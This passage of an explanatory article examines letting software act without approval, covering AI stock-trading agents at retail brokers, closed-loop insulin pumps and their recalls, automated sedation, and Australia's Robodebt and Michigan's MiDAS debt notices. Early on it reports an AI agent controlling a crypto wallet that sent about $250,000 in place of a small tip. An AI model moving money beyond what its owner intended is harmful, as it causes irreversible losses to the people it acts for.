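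Agents may become more important at smaller brokers. Moomoo introduced agent trading in April, and its US head, Neil McDonald, told the Journal that agents could account for about 20% of the broker's trading volume by the end of the year. McDonald is forecasting the use of a service his company sells. Several European brokers are more cautious and require the customer to approve each order.

Some agents control a cryptocurrency wallet directly, with no broker between them and the market. One of them sent about $250,000 instead of a small tip. A person tipping a few dollars would probably have noticed the difference, and a hard limit of $100 per transfer would have stopped it. Without a broker, the owner has to set that limit.

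### Which professional controls reach these customers

A private customer's order can reach a US exchange only through a broker covered by the market access rule, so the broker's checks on price, size and credit apply whether a person or an AI agent wrote the order. Most of the other protections apply only to firms, so the customer has to replace them or do without.

| Protection | Professional firm | Private customer with an agent |
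|---|---|---|
| Price, size and duplicate checks | Required in the US; the EU requires price and size checks | The broker's checks apply |
| Credit limit | Required in the US and EU | Applies, but may allow the agent to spend the whole account |
| Testing before use | Required in the EU | Up to the customer |
| Sign-off on changes | Required in the EU, by a designated person | The customer can rewrite the instructions at any time |
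| Independent monitoring | Required in the EU | Usually nobody except the customer |
| Kill function | Required in the EU | The customer can disable the agent, but must deal with open orders separately |

The broker's checks, such as the credit limit, aren't enough to protect the customer. Suppose a customer puts $10,000 into an agent's account and asks for a cautious mix of shares, but the agent spends all of it on shares in one small company. The order doesn't breach the credit limit because the customer can pay for it. The broker and the market are safe, but the customer's $10,000 now depends on one company's share price.

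Besides choosing an account that can't borrow, a private customer can keep approvals on while the agent handles small amounts. Before the agent starts, the customer can also write down a limit on how much it may hold in one company. If the broker can't enforce that limit, the customer needs to check the holdings against it every day or leave approvals on. Robinhood warns that agents' strategies may move quickly and be hard to monitor or stop in real time.

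### Do language models trade well?

Limits matter less if the agent rarely makes bad decisions, but there is little evidence that language models invest better than a cheap index fund, which holds a whole market.

Testing a trading model on old prices is unreliable, because its training data may show which shares later rose. If told to invest as if it were January 2023, the model could choose Nvidia because its training data covered the following years. A fair test uses only prices from after the model's training ended, and ideally real money, since a simulation may assume that the model can always trade at the displayed price.

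In Alpha Arena, a live contest that the company Nof1 ran in October and November 2025, six language models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency contracts with borrowed money. Two made profits of about 22% and 5%, and the other four lost between about 31% and 63%. The contest lasted less than three weeks and each model had one account, so the ranking may be mostly luck. But the losses show how fast an agent can lose money when it is allowed to borrow.

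In a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper described by the Hindustan Times, researchers asked AI models to build a general investment strategy. The models recommended concentrated portfolios and favoured highly valued companies and those with the most media coverage. These portfolios didn't appear to do better than passive benchmarks. Since a concentrated portfolio usually varies more in value than an index, the investor would be taking extra risk for no extra return.

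Some customers report much better results. One 19-year-old investor told the Journal that an agent trading options had turned $3,000 into $8,000 within a few months. He may have a good strategy, but stories like this are weak evidence. If 150,000 people each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a gain through luck alone, about 150 would have a similar story. People who lost money are also less likely to talk to a reporter.

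Even an honest record takes a very long time to prove skill. Suppose an agent beats the index by an average of d percentage points a year, and this gap varies from year to year with a standard deviation of s. After T years, the uncertainty in the average gap is s ÷ √T. For the average to be twice its uncertainty, a common minimum standard, the agent needs:

T = (2 × s ÷ d)²

With d = 3 and s = 15, that is 100 years. An agent that beat the index by an extraordinary 10 points a year would still need nine years. The model behind it will probably change several times in that period, so the record would describe agents no longer in use.

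A customer can learn much sooner whether an agent follows instructions. In a few weeks of small trades, they can count how often it bought the wrong share, exceeded an agreed limit or traded when it should have waited. Good results don't show that the strategy will make money.

Fees also matter for small accounts. Robinhood's store of research tools for agents charges $5 to $30 a month per tool after a free month, according to TradingPedia. On a $1,000 account, a $5 subscription costs 6% a year and a $30 subscription 36%, so the agent would have to beat the index by that many percentage points before fees to match it after fees.

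### When many agents make the same trade

An agent that buys the wrong stock mainly hurts its owner. But if thousands of agents buy the same stock and later sell it together, they can move its price for everyone. This is called herding, and the risk rises when agents use the same few models and read the same public news.

Suppose 150,000 agents each hold $1,000 of a company's shares and sell on the same bad news. Each order is small enough to pass its broker's limits, but together they come to $150 million. That is about 1% of the $14.8 billion of shares that Robinhood customers traded on an average day in October 2026, and the market for a large company's shares could probably absorb the sales. For a little-known company, $150 million might be more than a normal week's trading. The price would fall sharply, and any agent instructed to sell after a 5% fall would then sell too.

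In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar AI models could take similar positions and react in the same way under stress. It also thought that AI could make markets more efficient.

The concern has a precedent in the "quant meltdown" of August 2007, when several funds that used mathematical models rushed to sell at the same time and suffered deep losses. The managers had built their strategies separately, so separate ownership is not enough to prevent herding. According to the working paper, language models also tend to favour the same kinds of company. Irene Aldridge, a former quantitative trader who studies AI in finance, told the Journal that agents searching the same public data could crowd into similar positions and make markets more volatile.

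However, customers give their agents very different jobs. One customer the Journal interviewed uses an agent to follow large options trades, and another uses one to decide when to sell options contracts, so two agents built on the same model may trade in opposite directions. The models in the working paper received a general request, which leaves much more to the model's own tendencies than a specific strategy does. People herd too, and private investors had already driven up a group of chip stocks in 2026. Agents make markets less stable only if they act more alike than the people they replace, and nobody has measured well whether they do.

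The concern seems to justify collecting data now, while agents hold little money. Brokers could record which model placed each order and report how much of each share's trading came from each model. Regulators would then see crowding before a crisis. A broker's limits on each customer can't prevent crowding, but circuit breakers can slow a fall caused by many agents selling at once, because they respond to the price no matter who is selling.

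### Who supervises a customer's own agent

Regulators have mostly applied existing duties to firms that use AI, which leaves a gap when a private person builds the agent. FINRA's warning about agents that act without human approval, for example, was for brokers. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* page advises brokers to test their market access controls periodically, as the basis for the chief executive's certificate. It also refers to a requirement that employees who design or significantly modify trading algorithms register with FINRA. A private customer who writes a strategy for an agent does similar work without registering.

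The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures markets, similarly said in a December 2024 staff advisory that the firms it regulates must meet their existing obligations whether or not they use AI. It has also warned the public against promises that AI trading bots will make them rich. In Britain, the FCA set up the Mills Review in January 2026 to examine how AI could change retail finance, including through agents that act for customers.

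The Swedish business news site Realtid compares trading agents that people build themselves with Avanza Sigma, a service in which an algorithm chooses individual shares for customers with at least a million kronor to invest. Avanza needs a licence, must assess whether the service suits the customer, and has to handle complaints. Someone who connects a chatbot to their own account has none of these protections, and the Swedish regulator is not responsible for supervising private individuals' agents.

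In the terms of its employee test, Robinhood told users not to send complaints through the agent's chat, because the agent doesn't record or forward them. A customer who finds unwanted trades should disable the agent, cancel any open orders and contact the broker's support staff directly.

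## Letting software adjust doses

Nobody can take back insulin once a pump has delivered it, whereas a customer can usually reverse an unwanted trade at some cost. Even so, automated pumps have been changing doses for about ten years without a person approving each change, and researchers have tested them far more thoroughly than they have tested trading agents.

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers glucose (sugar) in the blood, so they have to supply it themselves. Too much insulin can lower glucose enough to cause confusion, seizures and, rarely, death. Glucose rises when they have too little, and several hours without any insulin can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Most patients aim to keep their glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), the unit used in US clinics.

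### From one reading to the next

A sensor worn on the skin measures glucose in the fluid between the cells, where changes lag behind those in the blood. The review *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* points out that the lag matters most when glucose is changing quickly, such as after a meal or during exercise. If blood glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute and the sensor is 10 minutes behind, it will read 90 when the true level is 70.

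The software therefore uses a prediction as well as the latest reading. Current systems mostly look 30 to 60 minutes ahead, according to *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes*. Commercial pumps turn these figures into a dose with one of three types of control formula, which *Automating insulin delivery through pump and continuous glucose monitoring connectivity* describes. Proportional-integral-derivative control adds up three terms:

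insulin rate = A × gap + B × sum of past gaps + C × rate of change

The gap is measured glucose minus the target, and A, B and C are constants chosen for the wearer. The first term responds to how high glucose is now, and the second adds insulin if glucose has been high for hours. The third cuts insulin when glucose is falling fast, even if it is still above target. Model predictive control instead simulates the wearer's glucose under different doses, picks the dose that keeps it closest to the target, and repeats the calculation after each new reading. Fuzzy logic imitates the decisions diabetes clinicians would make from the same readings.

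The pump then delivers fast-acting insulin by changing the steady background rate or adding a correction dose. Insulin under the skin takes roughly an hour to reach its full effect and keeps working for several hours. The software gets a new reading every five minutes, so it makes about 12 more decisions before the readings show most of the effect of the first.

This delay is also why most systems aren't fully automatic. By the time the sensor detects a meal, it is too late for insulin to prevent the rise in blood sugar, so wearers enter the carbohydrate content and take a dose before eating. *Closed-loop systems* calls these pumps "hybrid" for that reason. The iLet pump requires less input, using the wearer's body weight as a starting point and only a rough description of each meal.

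### Limits on what the pump delivers

The most important safeguard is to subtract the insulin that is still working from earlier doses:

dose = (measured glucose − target) ÷ fall per unit − insulin still active

Suppose glucose is 210, the target is 110 and one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50. The formula gives 2 units. Five minutes later, glucose is still about 210 because the insulin has barely started to work. Without the last term, the pump would deliver another 2 units at every reading, or 24 units in an hour instead of 2.

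Caps protect against errors in the formula itself. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) as guidance for devices that measure something in the body and adjust treatment in response. The guidance suggests that manufacturers consider upper and lower limits on delivery, a limit on the total over time and a limit on how fast the rate can change. The total should include any drug that the body has not yet responded to.

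Pumps can also suspend insulin. *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy* distinguishes pumps that do so when glucose drops below a threshold from those that do so when they predict that it will. Prediction is better suited to insulin because the drug acts slowly, and insulin delivered before glucose reaches the threshold will keep lowering glucose afterwards.

If the sensor drops out, the pump needs a safe state that keeps delivering insulin, because pump wearers use only fast-acting insulin and have no long-acting dose to fall back on. The Omnipod 5 switches to a limited mode after 20 minutes without sensor data, according to its clearance file as published by Innolitics. It then delivers no more than the wearer's programmed background rate until valid readings resume, when it returns to full automation.

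The wearer supervises the system without approving each dose. They turn automation on, announce meals, respond to alarms and can take over manually. The FDA warns that people in this role may check less often, trust the device too much and lose the skill to manage without it. Automation can also hide a problem by compensating for it. If an infection starts to raise someone's glucose, the pump may keep the reading normal by giving more and more insulin, so the high-glucose alarm never sounds. The FDA therefore suggests telling users when a device has been delivering at its maximum for longer than expected without reaching its target.

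### A false reading, worked through

The numbers in this example are an illustration only and are not treatment advice. Suppose someone's true glucose is 100, but the sensor reads 300. The target is 110, one unit lowers glucose by 50, and no earlier correction is still active. The formula gives:

(300 − 110) ÷ 50 = 3.8 units

The right correction is zero, since glucose is already below the target. If the pump delivered all 3.8 units, the calculated drop would be 190, from 100 to −90. Glucose can't go below zero, but the wearer's glucose would fall dangerously low unless they ate or somebody treated them.

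Now suppose the pump can deliver at most 0.2 units of correction in any five minutes. The table shows what the wearer's glucose would be once the extra insulin had taken full effect, if they ate nothing.

| How long the sensor reads 300 | Extra insulin delivered | Resulting glucose |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.2 units | 90 |
| 15 minutes | 0.6 units | 70 |
| 30 minutes | 1.2 units | 40 |
| 60 minutes | 2.4 units | Below zero on paper |

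The cap makes a brief error harmless, but an error that lasts half an hour is still dangerous. A second limit, on the total correction insulin active at one time, would help. If it were 0.6 units, the pump would reach the limit after 15 minutes and could then add insulin only as earlier doses wore off. Glucose would fall much more slowly, giving the wearer more time to notice, but in a long fault it would still drop below 70. The same limit would also undertreat a wearer whose glucose really was 300, who would need 3.8 units and would stay high for many hours. No setting removes both risks, so designers have to choose between them.

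Most of the other safeguards fail here because they use the same sensor. At a reading of 300, low-glucose suspension doesn't start and the low alarm doesn't sound. The wearer may feel shaky and check with a finger-prick meter, which doesn't rely on the sensor, but they are less likely to notice symptoms while asleep. Software can catch some false readings by how fast they change. A jump from 100 to 300 in five minutes is 40 mg/dL a minute, far faster than glucose normally changes. This check would miss a sensor that drifts upwards over several hours.

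A false low causes harm more slowly than a false high, so the wearer has much longer to notice. If true glucose is 100 and the sensor reads 50, the formula gives −1.2 units. The pump can't remove insulin, so it can only stop delivering it. If the wearer normally gets 0.8 units of background insulin an hour, six hours without it leaves them 4.8 units short, enough to raise glucose by 240, to 340. The wearer may raise it further by eating sugar to treat the false low.

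### What happened in trials

Trials usually report time in range, the share of the day when a person's glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL. They also count severe lows, episodes in which the person needs someone else's help.

In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) assigned 112 people to Control-IQ, dosing software from the US manufacturer Tandem, and 56 to a pump and sensor without closed-loop control. The share of time that blood glucose was in the target range rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ and stayed at 59% in the other group. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. Nobody had severe low blood glucose, though one person using Control-IQ developed ketoacidosis.

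The trial was too small to show that severe lows are rare. When no event occurs in N person-years, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 ÷ N per person-year. The trial followed 112 people for half a year, or 56 person-years, so the true rate could be as high as about five severe lows per 100 people a year.

The Bionic Pancreas Research Group (2022), in *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes*, tested the iLet, which leaves fewer decisions to the wearer. Over 13 weeks, 219 people using it spent 11 percentage points more time in range than 107 people on their usual treatment. They also had severe lows more often, at 17.7 per 100 person-years compared with 10.8. With so few events, the difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial doesn't rule out a real increase.

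More recent evidence covers type 2 diabetes, in which the body still makes some insulin but responds to it poorly. The FDA extended use of the Omnipod 5's dosing software to these patients in August 2024 (American College of Physicians [ACP], 2024). *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes* (Kudva, Raghinaru and colleagues, 2025) followed 319 people for 13 weeks to test Control-IQ+, a newer version of Tandem's software. Time in range rose from 48% to 64% with automation and from 51% to 52% without it. One person in the automated group had a severe low.

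Results outside trials look similar. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* (Breton and Kovatchev, 2021) analysed the pump data of 9,451 people who had used the software for at least a year. Their median time in range rose from 63.6% to 73.6%, and time below 70 stayed at about 1%. The study had no comparison group and left out people who gave up within the year, so the figures probably overstate the benefit. Together with the randomised trials, they are still strong evidence that automation improves average control. Rare, serious failures are harder to find this way, and most of what is known about them comes from recalls.

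### Recalls of sensors, pumps and apps

Two Tandem recalls in 2025 concerned the automated dosing itself. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) describes an error in how Control-IQ+ handled gaps in the sensor data. If glucose was above 255 at the start or end of a gap, the software could misjudge the trend and deliver too much or too little insulin. That record covers only 85 pumps. Tandem phoned the customers and told them to turn off automation, which left the pump delivering insulin at its programmed rate. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0232-2026*, a copy of the official record, describes the second fault, which could cause an unexpected automatic correction dose in pumps paired with Dexcom's G7 sensor. RegDataLab puts the number affected at 122,958.

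The sensor recalls are harder to classify. In November 2025, Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors gave readings that were too low. Abbott (2025) traced the fault to one production line, which had made about 3 million of the affected sensors sold in the US. By 7 January 2026, the company had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths worldwide, with no deaths in the US, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. The FDA attributes the danger to wearers' own decisions, such as skipping insulin or eating too much carbohydrate. These sensors can also feed automated pumps, which would cut insulin in response to a false low, but the FDA's notice doesn't include the number of injured people who used one. A Libre 3 recall in September 2024 involved false highs, which are more dangerous than false lows when a pump adjusts insulin automatically.

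In most of the other recalls, the pump stopped or the insulin never reached the body. A Tandem phone app drained the pump's battery, according to Cardiovascular Business' *FDA announces Class I recall after insulin pump software causes 224 injuries*. HCAM's *FDA Alert* reports that faulty speaker wiring could shut down Tandem's t:slim X2. MedTech Dive reports that the software in Tandem's smaller Mobi pump could falsely detect a motor failure. Insulet recalled Omnipod pods twice in 2026 because torn tubing leaked insulin. Daily Hornet's *Insulet Recalls Omnipod 5 Insulin Pumps After 18 Serious Injuries Reported* describes the March recall. The second, which Insulet announced, also covered models without automated dosing.

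The latest recall, in November 2026, involved a safeguard in some Mobi pumps that falsely detected blockages and suspended insulin until the wearer acknowledged the alarm, according to Newsroom America (2026).

| Recall | Reported injuries | Was automated dosing at fault? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tandem phone app, 2024 | 224 | No, the pump lost power | Cardiovascular Business |
| Libre 3 false highs, 2024 | 2 | No, but a connected pump could act on the reading | ACP |
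| Control-IQ+ trend error, February 2025 | No figure given | Yes | FDA |
| Control-IQ+ unexpected dose, August 2025 | No figure given | Yes | AI Analytics |
| t:slim X2 speaker wiring, 2025 | 59 | No | HCAM |
| Mobi false motor failure, 2025 | 4 | No | MedTech Dive |
| Libre 3 false lows, 2025 | 860, and 7 deaths | No, but a connected pump could act on the reading | FDA |
| Omnipod 5 tubing, March 2026 | 18 | No | Daily Hornet |
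| Omnipod tubing, second recall, 2026 | 24 | No | Insulet |
| Mobi false blockage alarms, November 2026 | 1,248 | No, a safety check stopped delivery | Newsroom America |

Nearly all the reported injuries involve a bad sensor or a pump that stopped, so someone who checked only the dosing formula would have missed those faults. These counts don't measure how dangerous each fault was, because a reported injury may have had another cause and the recalls cover very different numbers of devices. The two dosing faults may also have caused injuries that don't appear in the public records.

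A safety check that stops a system must rarely give false alarms. If 50,000 people wear a pump that wrongly stops once every 500 days, about 100 of them lose their insulin every day, some while asleep. A leak also makes the dose calculation wrong, because the software counts the leaked insulin as still active in the body and may hold back the next dose.

### How a dosing device reaches the market

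The FDA classifies software that recommends insulin changes separately from software that makes them. Innolitics' *21 CFR 862.1358* reproduces the regulation for software that recommends changes. Software that calculates a dose and commands a pump to deliver it is an "interoperable automated glycemic controller". The FDA created this category in December 2019, when it authorised Control-IQ, and published the rules in *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022).

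A new type of medical device normally starts in the FDA's strictest class. The FDA put these controllers one class lower, on condition that each one meets a list of special controls. Later products can then reach the market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to one already there. The manufacturer must, among other things:

- provide clinical data from the people who will use the device and the situations they will use it in
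- accept glucose readings only from sensors, and send commands only to pumps, that the FDA has cleared for the purpose, unless it agrees to an alternative
- show that treatment stays safe when the connection drops and when it returns
- keep a record of every command, confirmation, malfunction and alarm
- agree with the makers of the connected devices on who investigates complaints

The last item matters because an error may start in one company's sensor, pass through a second company's software and cause a third company's pump to deliver the wrong dose. Without a shared record, each company could blame the others.

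The FDA's nonbinding 2023 guidance refers manufacturers to IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for devices that control a bodily function in a closed loop. Under the standard, manufacturers specify how the system should respond, including how far it may overshoot its target and how long it may take to settle. They then test it against disturbances such as a meal, a noisy sensor or a failed pump, often on simulated patients before real ones. The FDA also wants evidence that when a fault puts the device into a limited mode, users can do what they need to in the time available.

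The guidance also warns about relying on evidence from a study that adjusted doses differently. Suppose a clinical study adjusted a drug once an hour using a fixed table, and a manufacturer builds a device that applies the same table every few minutes. The study didn't test such frequent adjustments, so the manufacturer has to examine how they affect the patient.

Updates raise the same problem. The FDA attributed the trend error of February 2025 to a change in the software's design, so a later version of a product with good trial results had a new fault. Since 2022, US law has let manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes, how the company will test each one and what could go wrong. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application each time. This speeds up repairs, but it also makes the company's own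 tests the last check before an update reaches wearers.

### Sedation, and software that learns

Software that adjusts sedation depends on reliable measurements. It can set the anaesthetic dose using electrical signals from the brain, but the FDA notes that other drugs, movement and surgical equipment can all disturb those signals. Sedation errors also cause harm faster than insulin errors, because an oversedated patient can stop breathing within minutes.

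Sedasys, a machine from Johnson & Johnson, gave the sedative propofol during examinations of the bowel and stomach. It monitored the patient's oxygen, breathing and responses to a vibrating handset, and reduced or stopped the drug if they worsened. A clinician had to authorise any increase, so the machine could act alone only in the safer direction. Pambianco and colleagues (2011), in *Computer-assisted personalized sedation for upper endoscopy and colonoscopy*, tested it in a trial of 1,000 patients and found smaller and shorter drops in oxygen than with standard sedation. The comparison group received different drugs, so the improvement can't be attributed to the machine alone.

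The FDA approved Sedasys in 2013 but required an anaesthesia professional to be immediately available. Johnson & Johnson stopped selling it in 2016 because of poor sales, not a safety recall. Many anaesthetists had opposed it, and having to keep one available must have weakened the case for buying it. A deployer should work out which staff the rules will still require before estimating the savings from automation.

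The FDA also let insulin pump software withhold insulin, the safer direction, before letting it deliver more. Medtronic's 530G, approved in 2013, could only suspend insulin when glucose was low, while its 670G, approved in 2016, could also raise the background rate. Suspend-only software still has its own entry in the FDA's *Product Classification*, and in February 2026 the FDA cleared a new Medtronic version that predicts low glucose (*510(k) Clearance Letter*, 2026).

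Some insulin pumps already adapt to their wearers. *Fully closed‐loop control with ultra‐rapid versus standard insulin lispro* reports that the CamAPS FX app recalculates how strongly a wearer responds to insulin and how long each dose lasts. The iLet adapts similarly, and both only adjust numbers within a control algorithm. The model in *An automatic deep reinforcement learning bolus calculator for automated insulin delivery systems* goes further and learns mealtime doses by trial and error. A separate layer suspends insulin if too much is already active, so a mistake in what the model learns can't lead to an unlimited dose.

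Manufacturers keep their pump algorithms secret, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of a commercial pump's algorithm is learned. In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe a learned model and its training data, but leaves the test plan to discussion with each company. None of the trials described here tested a language model, so they don't support letting one set doses. Utah's AI prescription service doesn't support it either, because it only renews prescriptions at their existing doses.

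### Why insulin suits automation

Insulin-dosing software controls one main quantity, blood glucose, which a sensor measures every few minutes. The effect of a dose appears within hours, while the software can still respond. The pump holds a limited amount of one drug and has a maximum delivery rate, so an engineer can calculate the largest dose it could give in an hour. The wearer can feel some errors, check them with a separate meter and treat low blood glucose with sugar. If the automation fails, the pump can return to a programmed background rate, which is usually safe enough.

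Few other drugs share all of these features. Warfarin, a blood thinner, also has one measurable effect, but a change in dose takes days to show fully, and many patients have a blood test only every few weeks. Software that adjusted warfarin daily would make most of its decisions without a new measurement. Patients on blood-pressure tablets can take frequent readings at home, but the tablets can also harm the kidneys, which a blood-pressure monitor can't detect. For either drug, software could prepare a dose change whenever new test results arrived, and a clinician could approve it. Waiting for approval would lose little of the benefit, because neither drug's dose has to change within five minutes.

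## Letting software send legal and official notices

A legal notice changes the recipient's position as soon as it goes out, even if the agency can later withdraw a letter it sent by mistake. The notice can start a deadline, and it often leaves the recipient to disprove a claim that the sender would otherwise have had to prove. Someone who misses the deadline may have to pay even if the claim was false.

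How much harm a wrong notice can do depends largely on what happens if the recipient does nothing.

| Notice | What happens if the recipient does nothing |
|---|---|
| Payment reminder | Nothing immediately |
| Letter before a court claim | The creditor can sue |
| Court claim for a debt in England | The creditor can ask for judgment in default, normally after 14 days |
| Copyright takedown request | The website removes the material, and it stays down |
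| Robodebt's letter about a difference in income | The department estimates the income and raises a debt |

An English court can enter a default judgment for a fixed sum without a judge considering whether the defendant owes it. The judgment stays on a public register for six years, unless the defendant pays within a month or persuades the court to cancel it. Someone who moved house before the claim arrived may first learn of the judgment when a bank refuses them a mortgage.

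### The recipient as the error detector

If nobody reviews a notice before it goes out, the first person to check it is the one who receives it. Recipients know things a clerk doesn't, such as whether they worked in March. But they may be ill, have trouble with official language, or have thrown away their payslips.

Suppose an agency sends 1,000 demands for money, of which 100 are wrong. Of those 100, 80 arrive. Of the people who receive them, 60 understand what will happen next, 30 of them can still find evidence, and 20 complete an objection. The agency learns of only 20 mistakes and may conclude that 2% of its demands are wrong, when the true figure is 10%. Its records don't distinguish the other 80 people from those who accepted that they owed the money.

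Failure to reply to a debt notice is evidence that the debt is real only if people who owe money are more likely to stay silent than people who don't. Suppose 200 of 1,000 recipients owe money and 800 don't, and 60% of each group fail to reply. The silent group then contains 120 people who owe money and 480 who don't, so 20% of them owe money, the same share as before the notices went out. Even if 80% of those who owe money stayed silent, and still 60% of the others, the share would rise only to 25%.

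### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used fixed rules and no language model, treated failure to reply as grounds for a debt on a very large scale. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, on the law blog barnoldlaw (2023), quotes the Royal Commission's overview of the process at length.

When someone's reported income differed from the tax records, the Department of Human Services told them to explain the difference online. If they didn't reply, couldn't explain it or agreed with the employer's figure, the software averaged that figure over the employment period the employer had given. That period was often the whole financial year, even for people who had worked only part of it.

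The person in the earlier example earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. The benefit here is A$550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. These rates are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Each fortnight in work | Each fortnight on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
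| Benefit paid | A$0 | A$550 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | A$0 | A$550 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | Not claimed | A$100 |
| Alleged overpayment | None | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the alleged overpayment comes to A$5,850, and Robodebt could add a 10% penalty, bringing it to A$6,435. The person reported everything correctly and owes nothing. If the employer had given the exact dates of the job, the software would have averaged the A$26,000 over the 13 working fortnights and found no debt.

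Averaging can also create a false debt for someone who was on benefits the whole time. At the same rates, a person who earns nothing in one fortnight and A$2,000 in the next should receive A$550 for the first and nothing for the second. If the software averages the income to A$1,000 a fortnight, it calculates an entitlement of only A$100 for each, or A$200 in total, and claims back the other A$350. The law based entitlement on actual fortnightly income so that people would get help when they had little or no work. Peter Whiteford, an academic who analysed the scheme for the Royal Commission, explained in Austaxpolicy that averaging works particularly badly for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

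### What staff had done before

The department had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt and treated a difference between them as a reason to investigate. The Royal Commission's overview describes several changes to this practice.

| | Earlier reviews | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | About 20,000 files a year, chosen for the largest differences and the strongest likelihood of overpayment | 20,000 notices a week after the full launch |
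| Who gathered evidence | A compliance officer, from the file, the recipient and, if necessary, the employer | The recipient |
| Use of averaging | In limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement | Automatic, unless the department accepted other information |
| Period covered | One year at a time | Several years, going back about five |

Under Robodebt, as many cases went out each week as had previously gone out in a year. The department also planned to examine 866,857 differences from just three financial years, even though officers had already dealt with the most suspicious files from those years. The remaining files probably contained less real debt.

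It was also harder for recipients to prove their income. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months, but the letters asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, and some employers had since closed. According to barnoldlaw's extract, the department deliberately left its compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online, and the debt notices didn't explain how the department had calculated the amount.

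The department could have predicted that many people wouldn't respond, because only about 40% of recipients made contact in its 2015 pilots. The letters went to the addresses on file, which for former recipients could be years out of date. By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

Keeping a person in the process would not necessarily have prevented the false debts. In 2015 the department's staff ran a version by hand, and they too relied on the tax figures to raise a debt when someone didn't respond. An officer told to apply the averaging rule would get the same wrong answer as the software. Officers in the earlier reviews avoided this error because their job included finding out what the person had earned each fortnight. Automation made it practical to apply the new rule to hundreds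 of thousands of people.

### Why complaints did not stop it

The scheme launched in full in September 2016, and in December and January newspapers and social media were full of stories about plainly wrong debts. Some people had first heard of theirs from a debt collector. The department paused the online system in January 2017 to make improvements, then resumed it. The scheme kept raising debts from averaged income alone until November 2019, almost three years after the faults became public. The formula for wrong actions doesn't account for this delay, because it assumes that a system stops once someone recognises the fault.

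One reason was that officials concealed the legal problem. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had warned that averaging might not comply with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 didn't mention averaging. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, the department supplied new internal advice that supported averaging and dismissed the 2014 advice by falsely claiming that the scheme had since changed. In April 2017, the Ombudsman concluded that the system was operating lawfully. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues while they were preparing the Cabinet submission, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct.

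A successful appeal could cancel one person's debt, but the software went on averaging everyone else's income, even when the tribunal had rejected averaging. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* refers to many tribunal decisions against averaging that left the scheme in place. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing important first-level tribunal decisions and making sure that senior officials see them.

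The government also had a financial reason to continue, because it expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from Robodebt itself. Ministers responded to the criticism by attacking the people who complained. A better channel for complaints would not have been enough, because the people receiving the complaints wanted the scheme to continue. In September 2019, the Solicitor-General, the government's chief legal adviser, advised that parts of the averaging process didn't comply with the law.

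By then, the scheme had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. The two amounts are easy to confuse. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* gives A$1.76 billion as the amount recovered, but that seems to be the total demanded, including debts never paid.

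In a 2020 settlement, the government agreed to refund the money, cancel the remaining debts and pay A$112 million in compensation. The claimants appealed after new evidence emerged, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. iTnews' *Gov offers another $475m compensation for Robodebt victims* reports that the additional payment needed the Federal Court's approval. With the cancelled and refunded debts, the total comes to about A$2.4 billion, according to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*. Refunds can't undo all the harm. The Royal Commission heard of at least three suicides connected with the scheme.

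### Michigan's automatic findings of fraud

The US state of Michigan made a similar mistake with unemployment benefits. From October 2013, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) compared claimants' records with those of employers and sent claimants a questionnaire when the two conflicted. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer used, and those who didn't reply within ten days could automatically be found to have committed fraud. The state then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

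MiDAS also followed fixed rules and was not a language-model agent. The agency stopped making fully automatic findings in 2015. It later reviewed 22,427 of them and found that 93% were wrong. A larger review in 2017 found that 85% of 40,195 fully automatic findings were wrong, as were 44% of 22,589 findings in which staff had played some part.

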